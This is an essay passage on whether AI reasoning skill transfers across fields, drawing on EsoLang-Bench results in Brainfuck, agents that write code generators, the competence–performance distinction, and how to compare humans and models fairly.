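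If shared methods drive transfer within mathematics, they probably also drive transfer to other fields. Much of programming, like much of mathematics, consists of breaking a task into exact steps, while a legal question may depend on how a court would read one word. That would explain why gains in mathematics carry over to code more reliably than to law.

### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck

Code is also a subject with an enormous amount of training text. To find out how much models depend on it, Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, set 80 short programming problems in five obscure languages. By their count, Python has between about 340 and 60,000 times as many public repositories as these languages. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands and a row of memory cells. The program

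[->+<]

adds the number in the current cell to the next one by repeatedly taking 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second. There are no variables, and a program that reads "5 7" and prints "12" also has to convert the digits to numbers and back.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the highest score in the obscure languages was 11.2%, and models solved problems only at the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by less than one point on average. In an earlier abstract, *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that high scores on ordinary code tests "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning".

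This applies the argument from failure to programming. But the designers of these languages made them hard to use, so the drop in performance from Python reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. The models also couldn't run their programs freely, since they had at most five attempts, and only one in the simplest condition.

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra removed those limits in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The models could edit files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run code any number of times. They could submit three answers to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies, so later training can't explain the difference in its Brainfuck scores.

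| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation only, one attempt | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with test results after each | 5 |
| Unlimited runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Unlimited runs, free choice of method | 79 |

When given a free choice, the model wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after its handwritten program for adding two numbers failed. Its Python program generated about 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Writing such a generator still requires knowing exactly what each Brainfuck command does, but it moves the bookkeeping into a language where variables have names.

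Across four of the obscure languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, so its earlier failures were poor evidence that it couldn't reason about unfamiliar rules. The six models' success on familiar work also provided very little evidence of how they would cope with unfamiliar work. All six scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real Python software, but their scores in the obscure languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, with the same freedom to run code.

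Describing the strategy to weaker models barely helped them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when it also received a small library of Python code for building generators. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved seven even with the library.

### What sets mathematics apart

Mathematics has four advantages as a subject for machine learning: exact checking, explicit rules, a great deal of text to learn from, and heavy investment by developers in training on it. Because the rules are explicit, a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it apart from known theorems.

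Python programming shares all four features, so transfer from mathematics to Python doesn't test how much a model depends on any of them. Brainfuck has exact checking and explicit rules but little text and almost no commercial value. GPT-5.4's success there suggests that a strong model can program in a language without much practice in it if it can test its work. Law has plenty of text, but no program can check most legal arguments, and the rules leave room for interpretation.

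An AI's proof of a famous conjecture is better evidence about how AI will do in other subjects where answers can be checked than about its judgement where nobody can say exactly what a right answer is. The proof doesn't show that this judgement is bad.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, their use of it on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance, so a speaker who loses track of a long sentence may still know the grammar.

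Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. Someone who makes a mistake once in 200 steps would get the answer right only about 37% of the time. We would still say they know how to multiply, because they can explain the method, recognise a mistake when someone points it out, and do better with more time and squared paper.

The same distinction could be used to excuse any failure by a model, unless it comes with a prediction. If a lack of working space or computation caused the errors, supplying more should remove them. That happened with Brainfuck, and with the random Boolean functions that models could solve only by running code. More time would not have helped Marcus's network, which would still have ended every number in 0. A lack of working space also doesn't explain why o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis, since the sum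 was short and the model could write out its reasoning.

A test score can also overstate ability, as MetaMath-13B's did on competition problems from its training data. The same happens when a person memorises the answers to an exam, and the obvious remedy in both cases is to set new questions.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The claim that people would easily pass a test that models fail is often made without giving the test to any people. When people do take the test, their conditions can differ so much from the models' that the scores aren't comparable.

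- **Time.** Olympiad contestants have nine hours for six problems, while AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved. Equal hours would not settle the matter, because a model can write far more than a person in an hour and can run on many computers at once. Studies should therefore report the total computation and its cost as well.
- **Paper.** A transformer that has to give its answer immediately resembles a person doing mental arithmetic. A person with a pencil should be compared with a model that can write out its steps.
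- **Tools.** If the model can run code, the person should have a computer too. If neither has one, the test measures careful execution as well as understanding.
- **Attempts.** As with pass@k scores, an unreliable solver can look capable if it has enough attempts, so both should have the same number. Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt, which is easy with a proof checker and hard without one.
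- **Preparation.** Both should receive the same instructions and examples. Nobody can equalise what they learned beforehand, since a model has read more mathematics than any person could, and a person has years of experience outside text. A task that is new to both reduces the problem.

The choice of people matters as well, because an average adult, a mathematics student and an olympiad medallist would set very different standards.

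EsoLang-Bench would suit such a comparison. Researchers could recruit programmers who know Python but have never used Brainfuck, and give them the same documentation as the models. Some would write programs without running them, and others could run theirs in an interpreter as often as they liked. If the programmers also solved few problems without the interpreter but most with it, the models' low scores would mainly reflect the test conditions. If the programmers did well without it, the models' failures would suggest that those models lack an ability that people have.

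Equal conditions matter when the aim is to find out what kind of ability produced a score. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a job should instead let it use every tool it will have at work.
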